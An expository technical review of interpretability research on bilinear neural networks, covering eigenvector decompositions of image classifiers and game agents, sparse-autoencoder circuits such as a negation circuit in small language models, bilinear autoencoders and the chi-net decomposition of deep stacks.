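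Pearce and colleagues trained a new bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue was enough to perform the task, and a picture of it showed the target in blue and the target's negative in red. Two smaller eigenvectors appeared to fit quirks of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting such quirks. The analysis required no images, no hint and no plots of activations. The bilinear network made the comparison with a single direction that a reader could see, whereas the ReLU network spread it over 79 neurons.

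The task does suit a bilinear layer unusually well. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reduce the rule to a single number s, the dot product of the image with the target after subtracting ½ from each of the target's pixels. An image gets the label 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and the label 1 otherwise. The expression

(s + 17,305)(s + 7,762)

is negative inside that range and positive outside it. It is also exactly what one bilinear neuron with biases computes. At s = −10,000 the factors are 7,305 and −2,238, so the product is negative and the label is 0. At s = −20,000 both factors are negative, so the label is 1. A task whose rule fits into one neuron can't show whether the method would find a rule that needs twenty.

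Pearce and colleagues also knew the answer, since it had been public for over a year. They acknowledge that their method does not work on Casper's original network. Training a different network can't explain an existing ReLU network, because the new one may learn a different solution. Still, this is the best test of meaning among the image experiments, because there was a correct picture to compare the eigenvector with.

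### Masks that change the answer

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to attack the digit classifier. They made masks, which are patterns of light and dark, and added them to every image to make the network mistake other digits for a chosen one. Suppose an image has a dot product of s with an eigenvector and the mask has a dot product of t. Adding the mask changes the eigenvector's contribution from λs² to λ(s + t)². If s and t are both 1, the contribution goes from λ to 4λ.

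The eigenvector itself would make a poor mask because eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one could raise several scores at once. Pearce and colleagues therefore took the top ten positive eigenvectors and calculated masks that each have a dot product of 1 with one eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. With two directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask for the first would be (1, −0.75). They did this using only the weights.

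Masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy significantly more than copies of the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network mistook more images for 3s. This happened even though the network was trained on noisy images, which should make it more robust. The comparison with shuffled masks rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same strength would have done as much damage.

The masks show that these directions have a causal effect on the network's answers. This was expected, because the decomposition is exact and the formula already gives the change in each score. But the masks also raise a problem for the method's defenders, because the eigenvector resembles a 3 and the mask built from it looks nothing like one. Someone who concluded from the picture that this part of the network "detects 3s" would not expect the mask to activate it, even though the exact formula predicts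 the mask's effect.

### The pictures depend on noise

The clear pictures come from networks trained on images with random noise added to every pixel. In the standard setup, the noise has a size of 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for an average digit. Without this noise, the eigenvectors have large weights on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach.

A likely reason is that when a pixel is black in nearly every training image, a large weight on it hardly affects the error, and the network can use that weight to memorise a few unusual images. Noise makes the pixel vary all the time, so a large weight adds random error to the output, and training shrinks the weight.

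In the workshop experiments, Pearce and colleagues found that noise alone raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, made the pictures even cleaner but reduced accuracy. Using both gave the same accuracy as using neither. So two networks with the same design and accuracy can have very different pictures, and whether a person can recognise them depends largely on how the network was trained. Pearce and colleagues suggest that regularisation may be important for finding the more interpretable networks.

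Defenders count the messy pictures as a success, because the network trained without noise does depend on those edge pixels and the decomposition makes this visible. Pearce and colleagues confirmed the dependence by showing that masks that changed only the outer pixels (those active in fewer than 1% of images) also caused misclassifications. They point out that someone who has seen the pattern in the eigenvectors could draw such a mask by hand. I find the defenders' argument persuasive, because a method that produced clean pictures of an overfitted network would be much worse.

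The paper's main text reports that more noise lowers the rank, so that fewer eigenvectors matter, but the measurements in its appendix show the opposite. They estimate the number of important eigenvalues by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values and dividing by the sum of their squares. For example, eigenvalues of 3, 3, 0 and 0 give 36/18 = 2. By this measure, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduced it. If the appendix is right, noise makes each eigenvector's picture clearer but leaves more pictures to examine.

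The results seem to depend on MNIST's tidy, centred digits. When Pearce and colleagues shifted the training digits by up to 7 pixels in each direction, the same pattern appeared at different positions in several eigenvectors, and the rank rose. The positions of objects in ordinary photographs vary far more than this. Overfitting near the edges persisted with the shifts, as it did with rotation, blurring and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

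### Would an ordinary network give the same pictures?

A linear classifier gets roughly nine in ten MNIST digits right, which weakens the digit pictures as evidence for bilinear layers. If an eigenvector's dot product with every likely image is positive, squaring that product doesn't change which images score higher, so the eigenvector acts as a linear template. A network can do well on MNIST without combining separate properties of the image, which is the computation the interaction matrix is supposed to reveal. Casper's task is a better test in this respect, because no linear rule can give the same label to both ends of a scale and a different one to the middle.

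Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, come closest to a comparison with ReLU networks. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons on MNIST, then found the quadratic function that best approximates it on artificial images with the same averages and correlations as each class of digit. This function accounted for over 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Its interaction matrix is like a bilinear layer's, so they could decompose it the same way. The leading eigenvector for the digit 3 started as noise, became recognisable as a 3 during training, and developed artefacts when training went on too long.

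So an ordinary network can also produce digit-like pictures, including the signs of overfitting. The bilinear version still has the advantage that its eigenvectors describe the network exactly, whereas the quadratic misses up to 5% of the ReLU network's variation. Its eigenvectors also don't depend on an assumption about what images the network will see. But the pictures alone can't show that bilinear layers learn more interpretable features than other layers.

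Belrose and Rigg also measured how much the ReLU network relied on linear patterns. They calculated its best linear approximation and removed that approximation's main directions from the test images. Removing four directions brought accuracy below 50%, and removing ten, out of 784 dimensions, brought it close to chance. People could still read the digits easily, so the network was using something a person would not notice, as it did with the masks.

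A later preprint partly replicates the eigenvector results. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, put a new nonlinear function back into the gated layer:

σ(z) = (z − c × sign(z)) / (1 + λ|z|)

with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5. It flattens out for large inputs, so that raising z from 1 to 10 raises the result only from 0.66 to about 1.67. They followed the procedure of Pearce and colleagues, including the noise, and again found recognisable pictures and a few dominant eigenvalues. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of about 0.95 or more to those of a bilinear network, and none fell below 0.5.

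Abohwo and Mosen see this as a way to keep the interpretability of bilinear layers without their drawbacks. However, as with SwiGLU, the eigenvectors then no longer describe exactly what the network computes. If they look almost the same as the exact ones, then eigenvectors can look convincing without being exact. Abohwo and Mosen didn't measure how far the output predicted from the eigenvectors was from the network's real output.

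Their accuracy figures, averaged over five runs of two-layer networks, allow a direct comparison of gated layers:

| Function in the gate | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 97.80% | 84.61% |
| ReLU | 97.70% | 84.22% |
| Swish (SwiGLU) | 97.80% | 86.77% |
| GELU | 97.89% | 86.81% |
| Abohwo and Mosen's function | 97.85% | 86.16% |

The bilinear network and SwiGLU perform almost equally well on the digits. On the clothing, which is harder, the bilinear network is about two percentage points behind. These numbers need confirmation because the preprint is rough in places and some claims in its text don't match its table.

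Neither paper reports the experiment that would settle this question. Researchers would train bilinear and ReLU networks with the same noise and weight decay, extract pictures from both, and ask people who don't know which network is which to predict how each will respond to new images.

### Bilinear layers in game-playing agents

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) applies the method to networks that learn to play simple video games from rewards. These networks use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. In the bilinear version, the layer applies two filters to each patch and multiplies their outputs. The interaction matrix then describes pairs of values within a patch, and its eigenvectors are small filters, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters. On four games from a standard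 collection, the bilinear agents matched a similar ReLU agent and occasionally did better.

One agent studied in detail is a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. It still solved nearly every maze when only one eigenvector per action was kept in its last fully connected layer, even though many of the deleted eigenvectors had sizeable eigenvalues.

Oozeer and colleagues report another result that sounds similar but means much less. The agent performed as well as before when they kept only two eigenfilters per channel in all the convolutional layers, but each channel is a single bilinear neuron, which never has more than two nonzero eigenvalues, so this removed nothing. They themselves call the individual channels an uninformative choice of directions.

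To find a more informative output direction, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier on the network's activations, to tell 2,000 mazes with cheese at a particular position from 2,000 mazes without cheese. They then used the probe's most important direction as the output direction for the bilinear layer before the probe. The strongest positive and negative eigenfilters together worked as a cheese detector. The positive one responded to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese, and the negative one suppressed the other patterns without erasing the response to the cheese.

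The decomposed direction accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the probe's weights, and it takes 16 directions to reach 90%. The probe also succeeded almost perfectly right after the first convolution, so its success at later layers may only mean that the network passes the information along. The deletion experiments removed eigenfilters channel by channel, so they don't show that the agent uses this particular pair to find cheese.

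Oozeer and colleagues report that they found it very hard to interpret the maze agent's parts without data. Looking at the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly, a standard way to guess what a part stands for, usually didn't help either. They needed a probe and 4,000 labelled mazes to get a direction to decompose, whereas in the digit classifiers the output labels had supplied the directions.

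## Do bilinear language models still need features learned from data?

The only obvious labels in a language model are the words it reads and the words it predicts. A one-layer model has little between the two, so a reader can describe its bilinear layer in terms of those words. The middle layers of a deeper model have no such labels, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) there. These are separate networks that learn a dictionary of features from a model's activations.

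### A one-layer model described in words

In their workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with about 22 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. They left out biases and normalisation so that the algebra would be exact. If Q is the interaction matrix for a possible next word, eᵀQe is how much the MLP raises that word's score when the current word is e. They added the contribution that bypasses the MLP to get a table of how strongly the model predicts that one word will follow another. The highest entries after "girl" include "named", "who" and "nodded", and the highest entries before it include "little", "the" and "young".

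Some terms combine the current word with its context, and their weights show which pairs of earlier and current words raise the score of a third word. For quotation marks, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head paired a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon.

Nobody had to search for features or run the model on any text to find this. It is probably the clearest success so far for reading a language model from its weights alone. But the weights don't show how often the head attends to the earlier word, and some of the largest entries in the word table were strange pairs, possibly noise. The lists are also very long, since a vocabulary of 4,096 gives each head about 16.8 million pairs of words for every word the model might predict.

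Eigenvectors can shorten these lists. Pearce and colleagues decomposed the interaction matrix for "swim", but the leading eigenvectors responded to grammar that suits any verb. They then subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "eat", and repeated the decomposition. To interpret each eigenvector, they looked at the passages that activated it most strongly. One eigenvector raised the score of "swim" when the subject was an aquatic animal, and another lowered it when the water was rain, a puddle or a bath.

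Most of these eigenvectors appeared to be monosemantic, but the strongest positive one was not. It responded to "love to", which can precede many verbs, and to people putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit". Both responses depended on a setting near water. The strongest negative eigenvector, oddly, lowered the score of "swim" when the context was about swimming. Pearce and colleagues suspect that it cancels cruder predictions made elsewhere in the model.

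They expected more mixing in larger language models, for a reason that follows from the algebra. Suppose that a and b are two unrelated patterns and that a single eigenvector points along a + b. Its squared response is

((a + b)·x)² = (a·x)² + (b·x)² + 2(a·x)(b·x)

If the patterns never occur together, the last term is always zero. One eigenvector then functions as two separate detectors, and nothing in training favors splitting it. Any passage of text contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary, so most patterns are absent most of the time. Pearce and colleagues concluded that eigenvectors alone would not yield monosemantic features and would probably have to be combined with a method such as dictionary learning.

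### Rewriting the tensor in an autoencoder's features

For the later paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million weights, again on TinyStories. They then trained SAEs on the activations entering and leaving its MLPs, using about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each SAE had 2,048 features.

An SAE has two directions for each feature. The encoder direction e measures how strongly the feature is present, and the decoder direction d rebuilds the activations from that strength. To describe how the layer produces output feature c, Pearce and colleagues use its encoder direction as the output direction, which gives an interaction matrix Q꜀. They then express the inputs through their decoder directions:

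z꜀ = ReLU(Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢᵀQ꜀dⱼ) zᵢzⱼ)

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the strengths of two input features and z꜀ is the strength of the output feature. The number in brackets is a fixed weight for that pair. (The SAEs in the experiments keep the 30 largest strengths and set the rest to zero, instead of applying a ReLU, so the formula leaves out that final selection.)

A fixed weight for a pair of features is more informative than the gradients researchers often use to trace features through an ordinary MLP. A gradient measures the effect of a small change at one input. Suppose an output is the product of a "negation" feature and a "sentiment" feature. In a sentence without a negation, the gradient for sentiment is zero, so sentiment appears not to matter. The interaction weight is the same for every sentence, so it shows that the pair matters even when there is no negation.

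### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues use this method to explain two output features in layer 4. Both respond to words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The "not-good" feature raises the scores of positive words that might come next, such as "good" and "safe", and the "not-bad" feature raises the scores of negative words, such as "bad" and "sad". The two features' decoder directions are almost exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

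The largest interactions for the not-good feature work like an AND gate. Some input features respond to negation, and others raise the scores of negative words. Neither kind does much on its own, because each feature's interaction with itself has negligible weight. Together they activate the not-good feature, which shifts the model from predicting "bad" to predicting "good". An input feature for positive sentiment interacts with negation in the opposite direction. These interaction weights are much larger than typical ones, which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

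The interaction matrix for the not-good feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A random symmetric matrix with 512 rows and entries of the same typical size would have eigenvalues no larger than about 0.18 in magnitude.

The product x₁x₂, with its eigenvalues of ½ and −½, has almost the same structure. To see how the circuit works, suppose that negation and negative sentiment are perpendicular directions, and that the two eigenvectors are their sum and their difference, each scaled to length 1. The trained directions are less tidy, but the calculation is similar:

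| Input | From the eigenvalue 0.62 | From the eigenvalue −0.66 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment only | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negation only | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negation and negative sentiment | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negation and positive sentiment | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

With only one ingredient present, the two contributions almost cancel. With negation and negative sentiment, only the positive eigenvector responds. In the last row the not-good feature stays off, but its near-opposite, the not-bad feature, should switch on. (Pearce and colleagues once call the negative-sentiment inputs "positive", which contradicts the rest of their account.)

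This is a clear explanation of a small computation, and it would be difficult to get from an ordinary MLP. However, neither eigenvector stands for a single concept. One combines negation with negative sentiment, and the other contrasts them. The SAE supplied "negation" and "sentiment" here, and a reader with only the eigenvectors would have had to guess that these were the natural parts.

Pearce and colleagues also found hints that an SAE for the inputs may not always be necessary. They compared the input features with two directions obtained in other ways. One was the difference between the model's output directions for "bad" and "good", which comes from the weights. The other was the activation entering the MLP when the model reads only the word "not". Both lined up with the matching groups of features. So someone who already suspected a negation circuit could have labelled its inputs with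 the output weights and one word of text, but would still have needed an output feature to decompose.

Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. The two eigenvectors predict the feature's true activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active, which correspond to about 44% and 58% of the variation. The AND-gate explanation therefore leaves out much of what drives the feature. They also don't report the stronger test of deleting the two eigenvectors from the model to see whether it stops handling negation correctly.

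### Two eigenvectors for most features

To find out whether other features are as simple, Pearce and colleagues examined a layer about two thirds of the way through each of three models. One was the TinyStories model. The other two, with 162 million and 335 million weights, were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. For each output feature, the researchers kept only the most important eigenvectors and compared the resulting approximation with the feature's actual activation.

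With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose with more. Two were enough to give most features a correlation above 0.75. The correlation was generally lowest for features that never became very active. The negation circuit, at 0.76, therefore seems fairly typical in how well two eigenvectors approximate it, even though Pearce and colleagues chose it because it was easy to understand.

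Pearce and colleagues count only the inputs on which a feature was active. This is sensible, because small fluctuations dominate on the other inputs and correlations there are generally lower, but it also hides false alarms. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, and the approximation wrongly responds to 1% of the others. There would be about ten false alarms for every real activation, and the reported correlation would not change. Anyone using two eigenvectors to monitor a model would need to know how often false alarms occur.

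The result is still surprising, because the algebra doesn't require a feature with 512 or more available eigenvectors to depend mainly on two of them. It held in all three models, although even the largest is tiny by current standards.

### A better-trained autoencoder makes the layer look simpler

However, Pearce and colleagues report in an appendix that they trained five SAEs on the same layer of the 335-million-weight model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated every feature with two eigenvectors.

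| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 60% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 61% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 65% | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 65% | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 66% | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" is the share of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions that the SAE's reconstruction preserves. The five SAEs are nearly the same by that measure and by reconstruction error, but the mean correlation more than triples across them. With the shorter training runs, the features fell into two groups, one that two eigenvectors approximated well and one they approximated badly. With longer training, features moved into the well-approximated group.

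The language model's weights were the same throughout, so whether a layer looks low-rank depends on the chosen output directions, which here came from the SAE. Suppose a layer has two outputs, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. Each output needs two eigenvectors, but a direction halfway between them needs four, because its matrix contains both products. If the products vary independently and by the same amount, the two eigenvectors for x₁x₂ have a correlation of only 0.71 with the mixed output. When a direction mixes ten such products equally, the correlation for two eigenvectors is only 0.32. An undertrained SAE whose features are still blends of several others could make a simple layer look complicated in the same way.

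If that is the explanation, the result is encouraging for both methods. An SAE is trained on a layer's output without access to the layer's weights, yet the longer it trains, the simpler its features become when expressed in those weights. That would be an odd coincidence if the SAE were only picking up patterns in the text. Researchers could also use the correlation to check SAEs, since it reveals a difference that barely shows up in the usual measures.

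A researcher who stopped training early would have concluded that the layer was hopelessly complicated, and the standard measures would not have revealed the mistake. The correlation was also still rising when the experiment ended. Even the best mean correlation, 0.59 with two eigenvectors, is lower than the 0.65 that Pearce and colleagues report for one eigenvector in their main experiment, which used smaller dictionaries. Nobody knows where these correlations would level off or how they depend on dictionary size.

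Searching the weights for output directions that need few eigenvectors might find good features without any data, but low rank alone isn't enough to identify them, since even a polysemantic bilinear neuron has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Comparing the SAE's features with random output directions would at least show how much simpler the SAE's features are.

### What comes from the weights and what comes from data

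The abstract of the paper claims that the method can identify circuits in small language models "directly from the weights alone". For the one-layer model and its word tables, that description is fair. For the negation circuit, most of the steps used data:

| Step | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| Choosing an output feature | An SAE trained on the model's activations |
| Naming the features | The text that activated them most strongly |
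| Calculating the interactions between features | The layer's weights and the SAEs' directions |
| Calculating the eigenvectors | The layer's weights and the output direction |
| Checking the two-eigenvector approximation | The model's activations on text |

Pearce and colleagues list this reliance on SAEs among their limitations, along with the fact that eigenvectors are not guaranteed to be monosemantic.

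The weights still give an exact account of how the layer forms a feature, which an SAE can't. An SAE alone could show that the not-good feature appears after "not", but not that the layer builds it by multiplying negation and sentiment. The evidence therefore fits Olah's view that understanding a network requires finding meaningful variables, but it also shows that bilinear weights make those variables much more useful once they are found.

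### Looking for curves and surfaces instead of directions

SAEs and eigenvectors both use a direction as the basic unit. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) question that choice in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. They look for concepts that fill a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface, in a model's activations.

Suppose a language model stored the month as a position on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. A single direction would respond to a few neighbouring months. An SAE would need several features to cover the circle, and nothing would show that those features belong together. But x₁² + x₂² has the same value everywhere on a circle centred on zero, so one quadratic function could respond to every month.

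A bilinear autoencoder has units of this quadratic kind. Each basic unit multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, as a bilinear neuron does, and combinations of units can describe ellipses and other curved shapes. The autoencoder reconstructs the products xᵢxⱼ of every pair of entries in the activation vector x, rather than x itself. With 1,024 entries there are 524,800 different products, but Dooms and Gauderis rearrange the error formula so that the training program never has to compute them individually.

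They applied this to a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that isn't bilinear itself. To find concepts with more than one dimension, they forced the units through a narrow bottleneck, which encouraged related units to share space. They then combined groups of related units and used eigenvectors to find each group's three most important directions. All of this used only the autoencoder's weights. To see what a group meant, they plotted activations from real text along those three directions.

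Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and published the most interesting ones. One plot showed the first digits of years arranged in a circle, and another showed different senses of "new" arranged in a triangle. From this small sample, they judged informally that most concepts lay mainly along one or a few directions, but that roughly half also had some curved structure. They left causal tests to future work, so no one knows whether the language model uses the circular arrangement of the years.

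*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, a follow-up by a team that includes both of them, makes a more systematic comparison on a newer Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. It tests three kinds of autoencoder, with units that are single squared directions, combinations of a few, or combinations of any number. In every layer tested, the unrestricted units reconstructed the activations best and the single squared directions worst. This is evidence that single directions miss something, although more flexible units usually fit better anyway.

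The most useful units were probably those that combined a few directions. Five dimensions captured most of them well, whereas the unrestricted units nearly always spread over many. Here too, the simple structure appeared only when the researchers required the autoencoder to use few directions.

A drawback of squaring is that it removes the sign, so a squared direction can't distinguish the not-good feature from the not-bad feature. For concepts that are opposite ends of one scale, a single unit may be a better description than the two features of an SAE. But anyone predicting the model's next word would have to recover the sign from somewhere else.

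The follow-up also found that the units are unstable. Individual units agreed by only 15 to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse activity. Yet at similar levels of sparsity, the spaces covered by each autoencoder's full set of units agreed by more than 90%. The autoencoders had found nearly the same structure but divided it up differently. The team suggests asking which division is easiest to interpret, instead of which is true.

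That is a reasonable response, and the result is further evidence that a model doesn't contain one correct list of features. But it doesn't remove the need for units learned from data.

### Other approaches in 2026

Progress on reading bilinear language models without autoencoders seems to have been slow. In their August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues describe interpretability as one of the least developed uses of tensor methods in language models. They discuss three substantive works, and only the one by Pearce and colleagues analyses bilinear weights. PolySAE adds products of features to an SAE's decoder, which lets the SAE represent a compound concept separately from its parts. TensorLens rewrites an entire transformer as one large tensor, but the tensor changes with every input. The survey mentions no method that finds meaningful parts in a deeper bilinear language model from the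 weights alone, though it isn't exhaustive, since its discussion of interpretability leaves out bilinear autoencoders.

Some questions about a network can be answered without breaking it into meaningful parts. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* presents a way to measure the similarity of two networks from their weights. One experiment followed an image classifier as researchers removed the digit 9 from its training images and later put it back. The measure showed the classifier losing its ability to recognise nines and then regaining it. The paper also includes a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and no MLPs. An engineer could use a method like this to detect that an update had changed a model, and by how much, but would still need features or labelled outputs to describe the change.

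Another option is to train models with far fewer connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. Earlier work had found compact circuits for particular behaviours in such models. The new paper examines whether people can explain single weights without choosing a behaviour first, and treats the raw weights as possible units of interpretation that need no decomposition. These models are not bilinear, but weight sparsity could work well with bilinear layers. A bilinear layer with few nonzero weights would have an interaction matrix that is mostly zeros. A reader would still have to work out what each remaining input stood for, but with so few connections, tracing an input back to the words that produce it might be practical.

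## Does the reading survive when bilinear layers are stacked?

Each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of two inputs. A second bilinear layer multiplies pairs of those sums, so its outputs contain products of four original inputs, counting repeats. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁², and the second layer multiplies them. The result is x₁³x₂, which at (3, 2) is 6 × 9 = 54. The number of inputs in a product is called its degree. Each further layer doubles the maximum degree, so a stack of L layers computes polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ.

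The number of possible terms grows much faster than the degree. With 512 inputs and a constant, each output can have this many:

| Layers | Highest degree | Possible terms per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,841 |
| 2 | 4 | about 2.9 billion |
| 3 | 8 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 6 | 64 | about 10⁸⁶ |

A six-layer stack with 2,048 neurons per layer is still a small network, with about 19 million weights, but it has too many terms for anyone to write out, let alone read.

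Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into this problem in 2022 when they tried to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different degrees. They never published the experiments, but they said on the organisation's podcast that the exponential growth in the number of terms was an obstacle. Reading a deep bilinear network requires learning something about the whole polynomial without listing its terms.

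### A stack as a tree of copies

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, do this by treating the stack as a tensor network, a very large table of numbers stored as several small tables that multiply together. Their design, which they call a χ-net, consists of a linear embedding, a stack of bilinear layers and a linear map to the outputs.

A bilinear layer is nonlinear because it uses its input twice. If we give the two uses different names, the product x₁x₂ becomes x₁x′₂, which is linear in each of x and x′ when the other is fixed. In a three-layer stack, the last layer takes two copies of the second layer's output. These require four copies of the first layer's output, and so eight copies of the input. The network can therefore be drawn as a tree with eight leaves, one for each copy of the input.

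All eight copies hold the same numbers when the network runs, but Dooms and colleagues can treat them as separate for the analysis, which lets them apply linear algebra to the whole tree. All branches at one level have the same weights, so a computer needs to store each layer only once.

The input also includes a constant 1, as in the earlier treatment of biases. Without it, a three-layer χ-net could compute only products of exactly eight inputs. Because some of the eight factors can be the constant, the network can also produce x₁x₂, or x₁ alone.

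### Finding the directions that the whole network uses

One way to simplify a stack is to apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) to each layer separately and keep the largest directions, but these may not be the directions that most affect the output. Suppose the first layer outputs x₁x₂ in one direction and 100x₃x₄ in another, and the next layer has zero weight on the second direction. An SVD of the first layer would rank the second direction far above the first, although the second has no effect on the output. The first KAN paper's measure of importance had a similar fault, which *KAN 2.0* corrected by working backwards from the output.

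The algorithm that Dooms and colleagues propose has three steps: orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

Orthogonalisation starts at the input and moves up. It splits each layer into a part whose output directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and a remainder, which it merges into the next layer. Suppose one layer computes h = 2x and the next computes 3h². Orthogonalisation changes the first to h = x and the second to 12h², so the output is still 12x². The factor of 2 is squared when it moves because the second layer squares h. By the end, all the differences in scale are in the final linear map, so a hidden direction can no longer look important just because one layer has large weights that the next layer cancels.

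Diagonalisation then works down from the output. At each connection between layers, the algorithm computes a square matrix G with a row and a column for every hidden dimension. For a hidden direction v of length 1, the number vᵀGv measures how strongly the rest of the network depends on v. The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues rank them by importance. Rewriting the layers on either side in terms of these directions doesn't change the function, so the description is still exact.

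Only truncation introduces an error. It removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. The size of the error depends on how much the algorithm discards at every connection in the tree, of which there are 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1. If the discarded eigenvalues at each one add up to no more than

ε² / (2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1)

of the total there, then the truncated network χ′ satisfies

‖χ − χ′‖ ≤ ε‖χ‖

where ‖χ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in the full table. (The condition printed in the paper squares the eigenvalues before adding them up, which would allow much larger errors. The version here is the one that the standard proof supports.)

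For an error of 10%, each truncation may discard at most about 0.07% of the total with three layers and about 0.008% with six. The bound also constrains the outputs less as the network gets deeper. For any input, the output can change by at most ε‖χ‖ times the 2ᴸ-th power of the input's length (including the constant). If that length is 2, the multiplier is 4 for one layer, 256 for three and about 10¹⁹ for six. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the change in the network's loss, the error measure that training minimises, to future work.

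The running time is proportional to Lh⁴, where L is the number of layers and h is their width. Doubling the number of layers therefore only doubles the running time, but increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 multiplies it by 65,536. Memory use grows with h³, and Dooms and colleagues expect memory to be the main limit for wide models.

### A classifier for street numbers

To test the algorithm, Dooms and colleagues trained a three-layer χ-net of width 256 on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. It classified about 85% of the test images correctly. They could remove about 70% of its dimensions without reducing its accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Removing 90% leaves roughly 26 dimensions, so each output of a layer depends on 351 pairs instead of 32,896.

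This comes close to the strict test proposed earlier, which was to delete the less important directions throughout a model and measure the damage. The loss, which also reflects the network's confidence, stayed about the same as they removed large parts of the network. It even fell slightly after they removed about 90% of the dimensions. They aren't sure why, but suggest that the network might have a core that generalises well and a long tail of accidental patterns.

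They also compared the effective number of dimensions at each connection, a measure of how many directions carry most of the weight:

| Connection | SVD of each layer separately | Decomposition of the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After the first bilinear layer | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After the second bilinear layer | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After the third bilinear layer | 229.2 | 5.7 |

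The last row is less impressive than it looks because the third bilinear layer feeds ten class scores, so at most ten of its output directions can matter. Any method that used the final linear map would have shown this.

The numbers in the first two rows are very low partly because interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices in the first two bilinear layers. Multiplying an input by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly add up patterns from the layer before. Without the constant, the effective number of dimensions is about 14 at every connection. A single dominant direction can make a measure of this kind low even when there are many other directions. For example, by the formula that Pearce and colleagues used for eigenvalues, one value of 10 and fourteen values of 0.5 count as only 2.8 dimensions.

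The network is therefore close to two linear layers followed by one bilinear layer, so the method for a single layer nearly applies. Dooms and colleagues took the leading eigenvector of the last bilinear layer for each digit and traced it back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. These eigenvectors, and the less important ones, show the same kinds of digits and strokes as those of the single-layer classifiers.

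The network as a whole is not linear, since a purely linear classifier gets only 23% of these images right. But a χ-net with one bilinear layer gets 83.8%, compared with 85.4% for three, so the extra depth adds very little on this task. The experiment shows that the algorithm can reveal that a deep network hardly uses its depth, which analysing each layer separately would have missed. It doesn't show that people can read a network that needs its depth, for example to combine four properties of an image that are uninformative in pairs.

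Even the near-linearity needs a stricter test. A small weight can matter if it multiplies two large activations, and Dooms and colleagues don't report how accuracy changes when the remaining interactions in the first two layers are set to zero. They also don't say whether the same structure appears without the added noise and strong weight decay they used in training, both of which affected the eigenvectors in the single-layer experiments.

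As in the single-layer classifiers, the leading parts alone can be misleading. For one image of a 3, the largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9. The network classified the image correctly only because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9.

Dooms and colleagues warn that deeper models may involve complicated interactions across several layers, which would be harder to interpret. Yet in their workshop slides, *Introducing χ-nets* (2025), they promised "Deep interpretability without compromise". Their results so far support the more cautious statement.

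### Making a whole transformer polynomial

A transformer with bilinear MLPs is still only partly polynomial. Sharkey's expansion had to take the attention pattern as given, because each head computes that pattern by applying a softmax to its scores for the earlier positions, and a softmax involves exponentials and a division.

A tensor transformer replaces the softmax with another multiplication. Each head computes two scores for every pair of positions, and multiplies them:

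weight = (q · k)(q′ · k′)

Here q and q′ are linear maps of the vector at the current position, and k and k′ are linear maps of the vector at the earlier position. Suppose three earlier words have first scores of 2, 1 and 0 and second scores of 3, −1 and 2. Their weights are the products 6, −1 and 0. A softmax of the first scores alone would give about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

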